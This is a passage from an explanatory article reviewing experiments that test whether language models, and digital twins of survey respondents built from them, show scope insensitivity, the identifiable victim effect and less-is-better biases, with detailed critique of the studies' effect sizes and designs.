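The nearest attempt is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*. It avoids the birds on the grounds that a question about WTP asks for the respondent's own preferences, which a language model doesn't have. The post instead asks GPT-3.5 what percentage of revenue a company might reasonably spend on a problem that makes each affected employee lose one working day a week, and varies the percentage of the workforce affected. The prompt requests a quick "gut" reaction with no reasoning.

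This substitution makes the answers easier to judge. If twice as many employees lose a day a week, the company loses twice as much work, so a sensible budget should rise roughly in proportion. No such calculation determines how fast WTP should rise with the number of birds. But the change also removes the charitable good and the personal sacrifice, which makes the question closer to a test of business arithmetic.

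## Donations to one named victim and to many

Unlike the question about a company's budget, charity experiments involve a good cause and ask respondents to give up their own money for it. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, told 16 models that they had just earned $5 and asked how much of it they would donate to children in need. The study comprises ten experiments and 51,955 usable answers. The prompts varied in how much they revealed about the children and, in two experiments, in how many children there were. Averaged across models, a single child with a full life story received $3.60, and a group of eight such children received $3.59.

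### The experiments on people

Most of the prompts come from an experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills each for filling in a survey, then handed each person a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing starvation. Others gave statistics on food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. People gave $2.83 on average after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

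Rokia's letter differs from the statistics both in identifying the victim and in describing only one. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, separated these two factors by describing either one child or eight, with or without identifying details such as a picture. Identifying details raised contributions considerably for the single child but had little effect for the group.

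A third experiment varied how many people were in danger. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people judged an intervention less beneficial when more lives were at risk, even though it saved the same number. For example, saving 100 lives would seem a greater benefit if 200 people were in danger than if 10,000 were. They named this psychophysical numbing, after the finding in psychophysics that the stronger a light or sound already is, the less people notice a change in it.

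Studies of these effects usually report their size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the pooled standard deviation). Suppose people give $3.00 to a named child and $2.80 to statistical victims, and individual donations have a standard deviation of $2.00. Then

d = (3.00 − 2.80) / 2.00 = 0.1.

Donations were higher for Rokia than for the statistical victims, with a d of roughly 0.9. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) later pooled 41 studies and found a far smaller effect, a correlation of 0.05, which converts to a d of about 0.10. Raiyan takes 0.10 as the human baseline for single victims and says the overall human effect is smaller still, but Lee and Feeley's correlation of 0.05 is already their overall figure.

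Even 0.10 may be too high. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (2024) repeats one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, under a preregistered plan. Participants imagined having earned $5 and chose how much to give towards a $500,000 drug that would save either one child or all eight. They offered about $3 in every condition, and neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a detectable difference. The paper also cites a reanalysis in which Maier and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the studies that Lee and Feeley pooled, and an average correlation of only 0.002. Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

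So a model that shows a strong identifiable victim effect responds more like the participants in a famous experiment than those in the large samples that came later. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment. When Raiyan asked the models directly about the effect, 94.5 per cent of the answers defined it correctly.

### Sixteen models with $5 each

Raiyan collected the answers in March and April 2026 from models from nine companies. Donations had to be whole-dollar amounts from $0 to $5. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt cast the model as a participant in an economics study and told it to answer "as a person would". This role is closer to a simulated survey respondent than Alexander and Kling's household adviser is, but it had no age, income or opinions. Raiyan ran each prompt three times at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, and ten times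 at 0.7.

In the basic experiment, the models gave $4.06 on average to a named child and $3.79 to statistical victims. The standard deviation was about $1.22, so Cohen's d is 0.22 (0.27/1.22). Raiyan describes this effect as about twice the human one.

That comparison is fragile. An appendix splits the same 3,726 answers by temperature, and its averages imply a gap of about 17 cents instead of 27. Three quarters of the answers came from a temperature of 0.7, and for those d is 0.10, the same as Lee and Feeley's figure for people.

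The average also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Named child | Statistical victims | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | $0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | $0.71 | 0.75 |
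| Llama 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | $0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
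| Llama 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

The gap in dollars is a useful check on d, because even a small gap can produce a large d when a model's answers hardly vary. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the named child only five cents less on average, but its d is −0.30.

The same problem affects Raiyan's argument that instruction tuning amplifies the response to a personal story. A base model only continues text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, d rises from 0.47 to 1.38, but the gap in dollars rises only from 86 cents to 99 cents. Most of the increase in d comes from the tuned model's answers being much more uniform. The tuned model's true gap could be larger than 99 cents, since it gave the named child the maximum of $5 every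 time. The smaller Llama pair doesn't settle the question, because the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to produce an answer in the required format.

Raiyan also reports that reasoning-specialised models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, reverse the effect, with a d as low as −0.85. That figure is for GPT-5.2, which Raiyan classes as a general flagship in the list of models. The only model classed there as a reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1, with a d of −0.43. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, has a d of 0.75, so the comparison supports Raiyan's view, though with only one pair of models.

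Several of the largest effects depend on the temperature. GPT-5.2's d is 0.44 at temperature zero, an ordinary identifiable victim effect, and −1.57 at 0.7, a strong reversal, so a test at only one of these settings would have missed the other result. GPT-OSS-120B's d changes in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 2.64. Kimi K2.5 has the highest overall d, 1.56, but it is based on only 35 answers, and the 15 given at temperature zero have a d of only 0.20.

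The wording of the appeal matters at least as much. In another experiment, Raiyan used appeals for severely ill children in Appalachia, Moldova and Mali, and d was between 0.99 and 1.26, about five times the figure in the basic experiment. Models gave $3.80 to a named girl in Mali and $2.80 in response to statistics about the region. They gave $4.08 to a named girl in Appalachia, so nearness had some effect too. But the prompt invited donations for "the medical treatment described below", and the statistical version described no treatment, so some of the $1 difference in the Mali case may have arisen because the named appeal fit the prompt better.

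### A preference for names and a response to numbers

A donor can favour named victims and still respond fully to how many there are. Another donor can ignore names and numbers alike:

| Donor | One unnamed child | One named child | Eight unnamed children | Eight named children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours names, counts children | $1 | $3 | $8 | $24 |
| Ignores names and numbers | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

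The donor in the top row has a large identifiable victim effect and a scope elasticity of one, while the donor in the bottom row has no identifiable victim effect and an elasticity of zero. We therefore can't tell from a preference for Rokia over a page of statistics how a donor, or a language model, would respond to twice as many children.

Donations can depend on whether a victim has already been chosen, even when there is only one victim and the donor learns nothing about them. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein asked for donations to build a house for a needy family. Some people read that the charity had already selected the family, while others read that it would do so later. Neither group learned which family it was, but donations were higher when the charity had already chosen. A measure of quantity would not capture this difference, because both requests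 were for one house for one family.

Raiyan also ran a version with the number of victims fixed, using six prompts that described one child in increasing detail. Adding an age to a bare description raised donations by 38 cents. Adding the child's gender, name and home town then lowered them to $3.27, and a full life story raised them again to $3.62. The name by itself did not increase donations. If these averages hold up, the models responded to a story, and "named victim" is a slightly misleading label for what raised donations.

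The basic experiment changes several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The prompt about Rokia describes one child and includes her story and a promise that the money will go to her. The statistical prompt describes millions of people, without a story or a promise about who will benefit.

### From one child to three million

Raiyan's seventh experiment varied the number of victims directly. It collected 2,492 answers to prompts about 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children facing severe hunger in Mali. Half of the prompts added a comparison to make the number vivid, such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" for 100,000.

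Donations fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28 per cent. The elasticity over the whole range is

ln(2.38/3.29) / ln(3,000,000) = −0.324 / 14.914 ≈ −0.02.

At −0.02, this is as close to zero as the 0.02 in the bird survey. The stadium and similar comparisons increased donations slightly for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

Raiyan reports results for three models individually, including R², the share of the variation in donations that the number of children accounts for. R² was 0.33 for Llama 3 70B, whose donations fell steeply, and zero for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B. For all the models together, it was 0.06. Granite's zero is weak evidence that the model is insensitive to the number of children, because it gave almost everyone $5 in the basic experiment and may have kept doing so. Qwen's zero is stronger evidence, because Qwen averaged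 $4.29 and $3.40 in the basic experiment and so does not habitually answer at the cap.

Raiyan calls the decline psychophysical numbing, but Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used that term for the effect of increasing the number of lives at risk while holding the number saved constant. Raiyan's prompts state how many children are hungry but not how many a donation would feed. The decline is closer to what researchers call compassion fade. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* explains that giving sometimes levels off as the number of victims grows, and sometimes falls. Diminishing sensitivity predicts only that it levels off. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) ties the human version of the decline to a value curve that rises ever more slowly with the number of lives and may even turn down. Raiyan says the models' curve has this concave shape, but a logarithmic curve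 that falls from the start is convex, steep at first and flatter later.

Results from people on such tests are mixed, so it's hard to say whether the models' decline makes them more or less like people. A meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, *Helping one or helping many?*, found a negative effect of group size. But FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists three failed replications of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' first study, and people in those replications showed the opposite tendency.

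Raiyan's single child is "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the larger groups have no names or ages. The step from one child to ten therefore removes the name and age as well as adding nine children. Using an unnamed single child, or starting the comparison at ten, would show how much of the 91-cent drop comes from the number of children.

It is also unclear whether a sensible donor should give more when more people are in need, as Raiyan expects a rational one to do. If $1 buys one meal, a $5 donation buys five meals whether ten children are hungry or three million, so a donor who cares about meals could reasonably give the same amount in both cases. A scope test such as the bird survey increases the size of the programme, whereas Raiyan increased the size of the problem and left the size of the help unstated. A donor might even give less to the larger crisis because $5 seems too little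 to make a difference, an explanation that Small and colleagues considered for some of their own results.

### One child or eight on a $5 scale

The comparison of one child with eight comes closer to a scope test, because the money is for a specific group's medical treatment. Raiyan again copied Kogut and Ritov's design and collected 8,275 answers:

| Description | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
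| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full life stories | $3.59 to $3.60 | $3.59 |

With no identifying details, the group received 20 cents less than the single child. With full stories, the averages were $3.598 and $3.594, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". Stories raised donations to the group more than donations to the single child, the reverse of what Kogut and Ritov found in people. But the large replication also found no effect of number, so the nearly equal donations to fully described children match the best human evidence fairly well.

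It is harder to judge whether equal donations are incoherent. In the human replication, $500,000 would save either one child or all eight, so donating to the group is plainly better. Raiyan specifies no amount in the prompts, only that the children need "adequate funding". If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, $5 does about the same good in either case, and equal donations are reasonable.

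The cap is a more serious obstacle. A donation that grew in proportion to the number of children would rise from $3.60 to nearly $29, and the models could not give more than $5. Even if every model had given the maximum to the group, the elasticity of the averages would have been

ln(5/3.60) / ln(8) = 0.329 / 2.079 ≈ 0.16,

which is below the threshold of 0.2 that Lopes and Kipperberg use. For the experiment with up to three million children, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.03. A single model that gave $1 for one child and $5 for three million would still reach only 0.11. No set of positive answers to that experiment could have passed.

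In the basic experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the maximum of $5 on every draw, whoever the victims were. Llama 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite 3.3 8B gave $5 to every named child. If these models also gave $5 to the single child with a life story, they could not have given more to eight children, and their equal donations don't show whether the number of children affects how much they give.

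The cap can't explain the whole result, though. If those five models gave $5 to everyone with a full story, the other eleven must have averaged about $2.96 to produce the overall average of $3.60. These eleven could have given the group about $2 more, but on average they gave it no more than they gave the single victim. Some of them may still have given more to the group and others less, since models moved in opposite directions in the basic experiment. Separate results for each model would show whether this happened or whether each one ignored the number of victims.

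An uncapped question would help more. Kogut and Ritov originally let people name any amount, and the replicators list their $0 to $5 scale as a possible reason for their null result. Without a cap, a model could answer $40 for one child and either $45 or $300 for eight, so the researcher could calculate an elasticity and see whether the models that always give $5 respond to the number of children at all. A finer scale would also pick up small adjustments, since a model that leans towards $3 now has to move a whole dollar to show any change. But stated maximums were unstable in Alexander and Kling's study, so an uncapped donation might shift more with the prompt than with the number of children. Stating the cost of each child's treatment would give the answers some anchor.

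### Asking the models to reason

Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small and colleagues found that deliberation made people less generous to Rokia, and Raiyan expected the same of models. The experiment used three kinds of instruction and a version with none, for 8,238 answers in all:

| Instruction | Named child | Statistical victims | d |
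|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reasoning nearly tripled the effect by raising donations to the named child while leaving the others unchanged. This is odd because the "ordinary" instruction told the model to consider how many people it could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars.

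The utilitarian instruction, which covered lives saved per dollar, marginal utility and total welfare, was the only one of the three that removed the effect (the remaining d of −0.05 was not statistically significant). Donations to statistical victims rose by 40 cents and donations to the named child by 15 cents. By contrast, in Small and colleagues' experiments with people, analytic thinking narrowed the gap by reducing donations to Rokia and did not increase donations to statistical victims.

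Raiyan suggests that ordinary reasoning lets a model add one emotional justification after another until the amount rises, but acknowledges that nobody has checked this against the written reasoning. The prompt format casts some doubt on this explanation. It required models to put the donation on the first line and the reasoning on the last, so a model that followed it exactly would have written the amount before any of the visible reasoning that supposedly inflated it. A fairer test would have the models reason first and state the amount at the end.

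Some models were again far from the averages. Under the ordinary instruction, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a d of 6.37 because it gave the named child $5 with almost no variation. GPT-OSS-20B had a d of −1.10.

Other ways of changing the models' approach had mixed results. In a study by Small and colleagues, people gave less to Rokia after doing arithmetic than after a task about feelings. The models also gave a named child less after arithmetic ($2.84) than after the feelings task ($3.35). Telling models that it is irrational to favour identifiable victims barely reduced this preference (d was still 0.27). When a prompt presented Rokia and a general fund together and let the model split the $5, Rokia received $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

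Teaching the models about the effect changed their donations differently than it changed people's, although Raiyan presents the result as a close replication. Among people, a short lesson cut donations to Rokia, the named child, from $2.83 to $1.36 and hardly changed donations to statistical victims, so the gap between the two nearly closed. Among models, the same lesson left donations to the named child unchanged and cut donations to statistical victims by 18 cents, which widened the gap.

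The utilitarian instruction makes models treat Rokia and the statistics alike, but Raiyan did not combine it with the experiments on the number of children, so did not test whether it would make models give more to eight children than to one. It plausibly might, because the prompt emphasizes lives per dollar, provided the scale allows a larger answer.

### What the emotion ratings can show

After stating how much it would donate, each model rated its reactions, such as how upsetting the situation was and how much sympathy it felt. In the basic experiment, these ratings correlated with donations at r = 0.35 for named children and 0.59 for statistical victims, so they accounted for about 12 and 35 per cent of the variation in donations.

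People showed the opposite pattern. In Small and colleagues' experiment, feelings and donations correlated at 0.55 for Rokia among people who had not had the lesson, and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other three groups. Small and colleagues took this to hint that emotion drives giving to an identifiable victim in particular. Raiyan notes that the cap may also partly explain the models' lower figure for named children, because ratings can't predict differences between donations that are all $5. Pooling different models can also create a correlation. If one model gives high numbers on every scale and another gives low ones, ratings and donations will correlate across the two models even if they are unrelated within each model.

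In the experiment with one child or eight, Raiyan estimated how much of the effect of identification was due to each emotion. Distress accounted for 27 per cent and empathy for 6 per cent. This kind of analysis assumes that the emotion comes before the donation. A person can feel distress before choosing an amount, even if they report it afterwards. But a model's later words depend on those it has already written, so a distress rating of 6 out of 7 may result from the $5 donation it has just stated. Asking for the ratings first, or in a separate conversation, would show how much the order matters.

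Changing the emotion and measuring the donation gives better evidence of cause. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here between $5 and $15, and the other must accept the result. Two methods of inducing sadness both led reasoning models to give more than in a neutral condition. This makes it more credible that emotional content in a prompt can raise a donation. But the game had only one recipient, so the result doesn't show whether emotion helps explain why eight children receive the same amount as one.

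## Cases where people value less more highly

A donor who gives $3.60 to one child and $3.60 to eight ignores the number of children. In some experiments, people go further and rate the smaller or worse option higher. Psychologists call this the less-is-better effect, or sometimes less-is-more.

The best-known example comes from an experiment on gifts that the psychologist Christopher Hsee published in 1998. People judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. A $45 scarf, for example, is near the top of the price range for scarves, while a $55 coat is near the bottom of the range for coats. Each person rated only one gift, so someone who saw the coat probably compared it with other coats.

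Proportion dominance is a similar effect in decisions about saving lives. People's support for a programme depends more on the share of a threatened group it would save than on the number of lives. A measure that saves 98 per cent of 150 people can win more support than one that saves 150. People can see that 98 per cent is close to the maximum, but few know whether 150 lives is a lot for a safety measure. Judging by shares would also explain psychophysical numbing, because the same 100 lives are a smaller share of a larger group. It also lends some support to Carson's objection that people in the bird survey may have gone by the tiny percentages in the questionnaire.

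Both effects are more extreme than the flat answers about birds, because people value the lesser option more highly. The effects appear when people judge each option separately. Someone who sees only one option needs a standard of comparison and takes it from the option itself (other coats, or 100 per cent). Anyone who saw both safety measures together would notice that they differ by only three deaths.

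The safety measures are a better test than the gifts because it is much harder to find a sensible reason for preferring the measure that lets three more people die. A scarf and a coat are different goods, and people can reasonably take "generous" to mean generous for a gift of that kind.

### The gift experiment on GPT-3.5

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran the gift experiment and 13 others on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. All 14 came from Many Labs 2, which repeated well-known psychology studies with thousands of people. Park and colleagues sent each questionnaire to the model about 1,000 times, at the default temperature and without personas.

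Among the people in Many Labs 2, the preference for the scarf had a Cohen's d of 0.78. For GPT-3.5, d was 9.25, about 12 times as large. As in the charity experiments, a large d can come from a wide gap between averages or from answers that hardly vary. Suppose the gap is one point in both cases, but the spread is 1.28 points among people and 0.108 among the model's draws:

People: 1 / 1.28 ≈ 0.78

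Model: 1 / 0.108 ≈ 9.3

The spreads are invented, but something like this must have happened, because a gap 12 times as wide as the human one would not fit on most rating scales.

Park and colleagues also attribute the figure to uniform answers. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers questions of opinion as if they had one right answer. In six of the other experiments, at least 99 per cent of the answers to a key question were identical, which made the planned analysis impossible. For example, the model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, while people in Many Labs 2 split about evenly.

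A model's answers can be uniform without reflecting a stable judgement. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs, but as strongly liberal in 99.3 per cent when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, because it chose the last option each time. They tried adding demographic details to the prompt for only one question, whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. This added no variety, and the model answered no in all 982 runs, whatever age, race, religion and education the prompt specified.

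Anyone who used the model's effect size of 9.25 to plan a human experiment would recruit far too few people. Detecting an effect of 0.78 with the usual 80 per cent power takes about 27 people per group, but at 9.25 two per group would seem to be enough. The confidence interval, from 8.67 to 9.82, does not reveal the problem because it covers only the randomness of the model's draws. GPT-3.5 got the direction of the effect right, though it matched the Many Labs 2 result in only three of the eight experiments that Park and colleagues could analyse.

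### Digital twins of 2,058 Americans

A few demographic details may give a model too little information to simulate a respondent. A digital twin has a much fuller persona, built from one real person's earlier survey answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves so that researchers could build and test such twins. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours on over 500 questions covering their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The survey also included 16 classic experiments on judgement, including one on the less-is-more effect.

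Toubia and colleagues built each twin by turning one person's questions and answers into text, leaving out the experiments the twin would have to predict. They put this text in a prompt and instructed the model to answer new questions as that person. People repeated the experiments in the last wave, so the twins' errors can be compared with people's own inconsistency.

An answer scores 100 per cent if it matches the person's and loses points in proportion to how far off it is. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 71.7 per cent, and people's own repeated answers averaged 81.7 per cent. Toubia and colleagues describe the twins' score as about 88 per cent of the human benchmark. But random answers score 59.2 per cent, so the twins closed only a little over half the gap between random answers and people's own repeated answers.

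### A gamble that looks better with a small loss

In one of the less-is-more task's three questions, people rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a game was "extremely attractive". Every version offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Otherwise the player won nothing, lost 5 cents or lost 25 cents, depending on the version. The average winnings are $1.75, $1.71 and $1.55, so the game with no loss is the best. People rated it the lowest, probably because $9 looks more impressive next to a loss of 5 cents.

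In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins of the same people with each of six models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). Each twin answered once, without written reasoning.

| Average rating of the game | No loss | Lose 5 cents | Lose 25 cents | Change from adding a 5-cent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.06 | 2.89 | 2.86 | +0.83 |
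| Qwen 2.5 Max | 2.12 | 3.94 | 3.55 | +1.82 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.02 | 3.58 | 3.60 | +1.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.79 | +1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.97 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 2.75 | 2.33 | 2.61 | −0.42 |

Qwen and Gemma exaggerate the human tendency to rate the game higher when it includes a small loss, gpt-oss-120b comes close to matching it, and DeepSeek V4-Flash doesn't show it. The two older DeepSeek models correctly rate the game with no loss highest, but they also rate the 25-cent loss above the 5-cent loss. Only Qwen rates the game clearly lower when the loss grows from 5 to 25 cents, but it rates both losing versions far above the game with no loss. Neither people nor any of the six models put the three games in the right order.

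Adding a 5-cent loss changes Qwen's ratings 2.2 times as much as people's, and the low variation among Qwen's twins makes this exaggeration look much bigger when the effect is measured by d, the change in rating divided by the spread within groups. Zhang and Ma report F statistics, which compare the variation between groups with the variation inside them. If the three groups were of equal size, these statistics imply a spread of about 1.32 points among people and 0.55 among Qwen's twins. The d is then about 0.6 for people and 3.3 for Qwen, more than five times as large.

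A model's overall record is a poor predictor of its performance on this task. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects in the survey, more than any other model, but it did not reproduce this one. Gemma reproduced only five of the 16.

### Saving everyone or nearly everyone

The other two questions test proportion dominance, although both papers classify them as less-is-more. One asked, on a five-point scale, how far people would support requiring a $300 fire extinguisher in every car. The extinguisher would save 100, 98 or 95 per cent of the 150 people who die each year in a type of car fire. The other asked, on a six-point scale, how likely people were to order a $500 seatbelt with a new car. The seatbelt would save 100, 98 or 95 per cent of the 500 drivers involved each year in a type of collision.

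| Average rating | Extinguisher: all | 98% | 95% | Seatbelt: all | 98% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.03 | 4.29 | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 4.93 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 5.90 | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.91 | 4.38 | 4.33 | 5.19 | 5.42 | 5.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.17 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.99 | 4.38 | 4.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 4.03 | 4.30 | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.31 |
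| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.54 | 4.59 | 4.63 | 5.09 | 5.25 | 5.32 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 4.42 | 4.54 | 4.56 | 5.16 | 5.36 | 5.42 |

These human averages are from Zhang and Ma. Toubia and colleagues report slightly higher averages for the seatbelt (4.44, 4.75 and 4.74), but the pattern is the same.

Like people, all six models rate saving everyone lowest in the extinguisher question. Five also do so in the seatbelt question, including the older DeepSeek models, which therefore show the less-is-more effect in a question about lives but not in a gamble. Zhang and Ma write that the DeepSeek models do not exhibit the effect, which is true only of the gamble. DeepSeek V4-Flash matches the human averages almost exactly for the extinguisher but shows no reliable effect for the seatbelt, which is a good reason not to rely on a single question.

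Qwen's response to the extinguisher is another case where low variation inflates an effect. Its twins already gave an average rating of 4.93 out of 5 when the extinguisher saved everyone, so the rating could hardly rise. It rose by 0.06 points, compared with 0.26 for people. But Qwen's implied spread is also much smaller (about 0.16 points against 1.08), which makes its d larger (about 0.37 against 0.24). Qwen therefore exaggerates proportion dominance when the effect is measured by d, even though its ratings barely change.

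Even with full personas, a model's twins sometimes gave nearly unanimous answers. In another task from the survey, people could draw a marble from a small tray with 1 black marble in 10 or a large tray with 8 in 100, and a black marble won $2. The large tray has more black marbles but a lower chance of winning, and 36 per cent of people chose it. Among the twins, 99 per cent of Gemma's, 87 per cent of Qwen's and 43 per cent of DeepSeek V4-Flash's chose the large tray, compared with at most 1 per cent of the other models' twins.

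Zhang and Ma count Gemma and Qwen as not showing this bias, apparently because they were looking for the human pattern, in which a minority choose the large tray. On any ordinary reading, these two models show the bias far more strongly than people do. Given Park and colleagues' results, it would be worth checking whether Gemma's twins still chose the large tray if the prompt listed the trays in reverse order.

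### Predicting the group and predicting the person

A digital twin is meant to predict one particular person's answers, and the twins did this poorly. Across the three less-is-more questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, depending on the model. Even a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. Some of the shortfall must come from people's own inconsistency, since they did not always give the same answers when asked again.

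Models that came closer to the group-level effect were not better at predicting individuals' answers. Of the six models, gpt-oss-120b came closest to the human effect of adding a 5-cent loss but had the lowest correlation with individuals' answers. DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest correlation and the best accuracy score on the task, 75.8 per cent, but got the direction of the effect wrong. Accuracy is a weak test of whether a model has captured the effect, because an answer near the middle of a short scale is never very far off.

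Zhang and Ma also report "profile" correlations between 0.78 and 0.98, which measure how closely a twin's ranking of the questions matches its person's. But there are only three questions, and most people agree more readily with a life-saving device than with a gamble, so a twin could score well without any information about its person.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used the GPT-4.1-mini twins released by Toubia and colleagues to test whether twins could replace part of a human sample. Before calculating correlations, they subtracted the average for each version of a question, so that a twin's answers would not correlate with its human counterpart's merely because both had seen the same version.

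| Task | Human d | Twin d | Correlation with own person | Largest possible gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-is-more | 0.739 | −0.243 | 0.078 | 0.61% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 | 6.74% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the largest fraction by which unlimited twins could reduce the variance of the human estimate. Unlimited twins could therefore reduce the number of people needed for the same precision by about 7 per cent for proportion dominance and by less than 1 per cent for less-is-more.

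Proportion dominance had the highest correlation of the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, even though the twins' average effect was slightly in the wrong direction. This is possible because the twins may predict who tends to support safety measures without predicting how "98 per cent" changes that support. The reverse happened in an experiment on whether describing deaths instead of lives saved makes people take more risks. The twins' d was 0.941 and people's was 0.761, but the correlation was only 0.003.

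Wang and colleagues simulated studies that recruited 90 per cent of their intended participants and used twins to recover the lost precision. In 500 trials for each task at the full size of the survey, the twins never recovered it. Doing so would have required a correlation of about 0.32.

Toubia and colleagues list less-is-more among the effects that the GPT-4.1-mini twins reproduced, but Wang and colleagues' analysis found the reverse effect in the twins. Toubia and colleagues tested for the effect in people with an F test, which detects a difference between versions in any direction. If they applied the same test to the twins without checking the direction, they could have counted a reversed effect as a success. The two teams may also have compared different questions or versions. Until someone resolves this conflict, the GPT-4.1-mini twins are poor evidence that models share the effect.

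### From ratings to prices

Most of these answers are ratings of generosity, attractiveness or support. A rise from 4.03 to 4.29 on an agreement scale does not measure how much more anyone would pay, and it cannot be converted into a scope elasticity. The seatbelt question is closer to a valuation because it states a price, as a referendum question does. Asking it at several prices would give an estimate of WTP for each version, but the survey used only $500.

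One task in the survey asked people to imagine that they had been exposed to a fatal virus at the cinema and to state the most they would pay for an injection. For one group, the injection removed a 1 in 1,000 risk of catching the disease. For another, it reduced the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Both injections prevent one case per 1,000 people, but the first removes the whole risk and the second only a quarter of it.

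People chose from ten prices, numbered 1 to 10, ranging from $10 to $5 million or more. Their answers averaged 3.27 for removing the risk and 2.20 for reducing it, where 2 stands for $100, 3 for $1,000 and 4 for $10,000. All six models in Zhang and Ma's study also gave a higher average for removing the risk. The differences ranged from 0.55 steps for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.92 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 1.07 for people. Qwen's prices were unusually high, averaging 7.48 for removing the risk, between the steps for $250,000 and $500,000.

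This resembles proportion dominance measured in money, but it is a milder failure because the two risk reductions are equal. Paying extra for certainty may also be reasonable, since someone with no remaining risk can stop worrying. A harder test would compare removing a 1 in 1,000 risk with reducing a risk from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Anyone who paid more for the first would be paying more for half the risk reduction.

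## Rating amounts one at a time or side by side

The less-is-better effects appear when each person sees only one option. Models' answers also depend on which other amounts are shown. The informal GPT-3.5 test about a company's budget gave an early hint of this. Its author asked about each percentage of the workforce in a separate chat. Above 25 per cent, the suggested share of revenue stopped rising, so the model suggested no more money for a problem that took one day a week from every employee than for one that affected a third of them.

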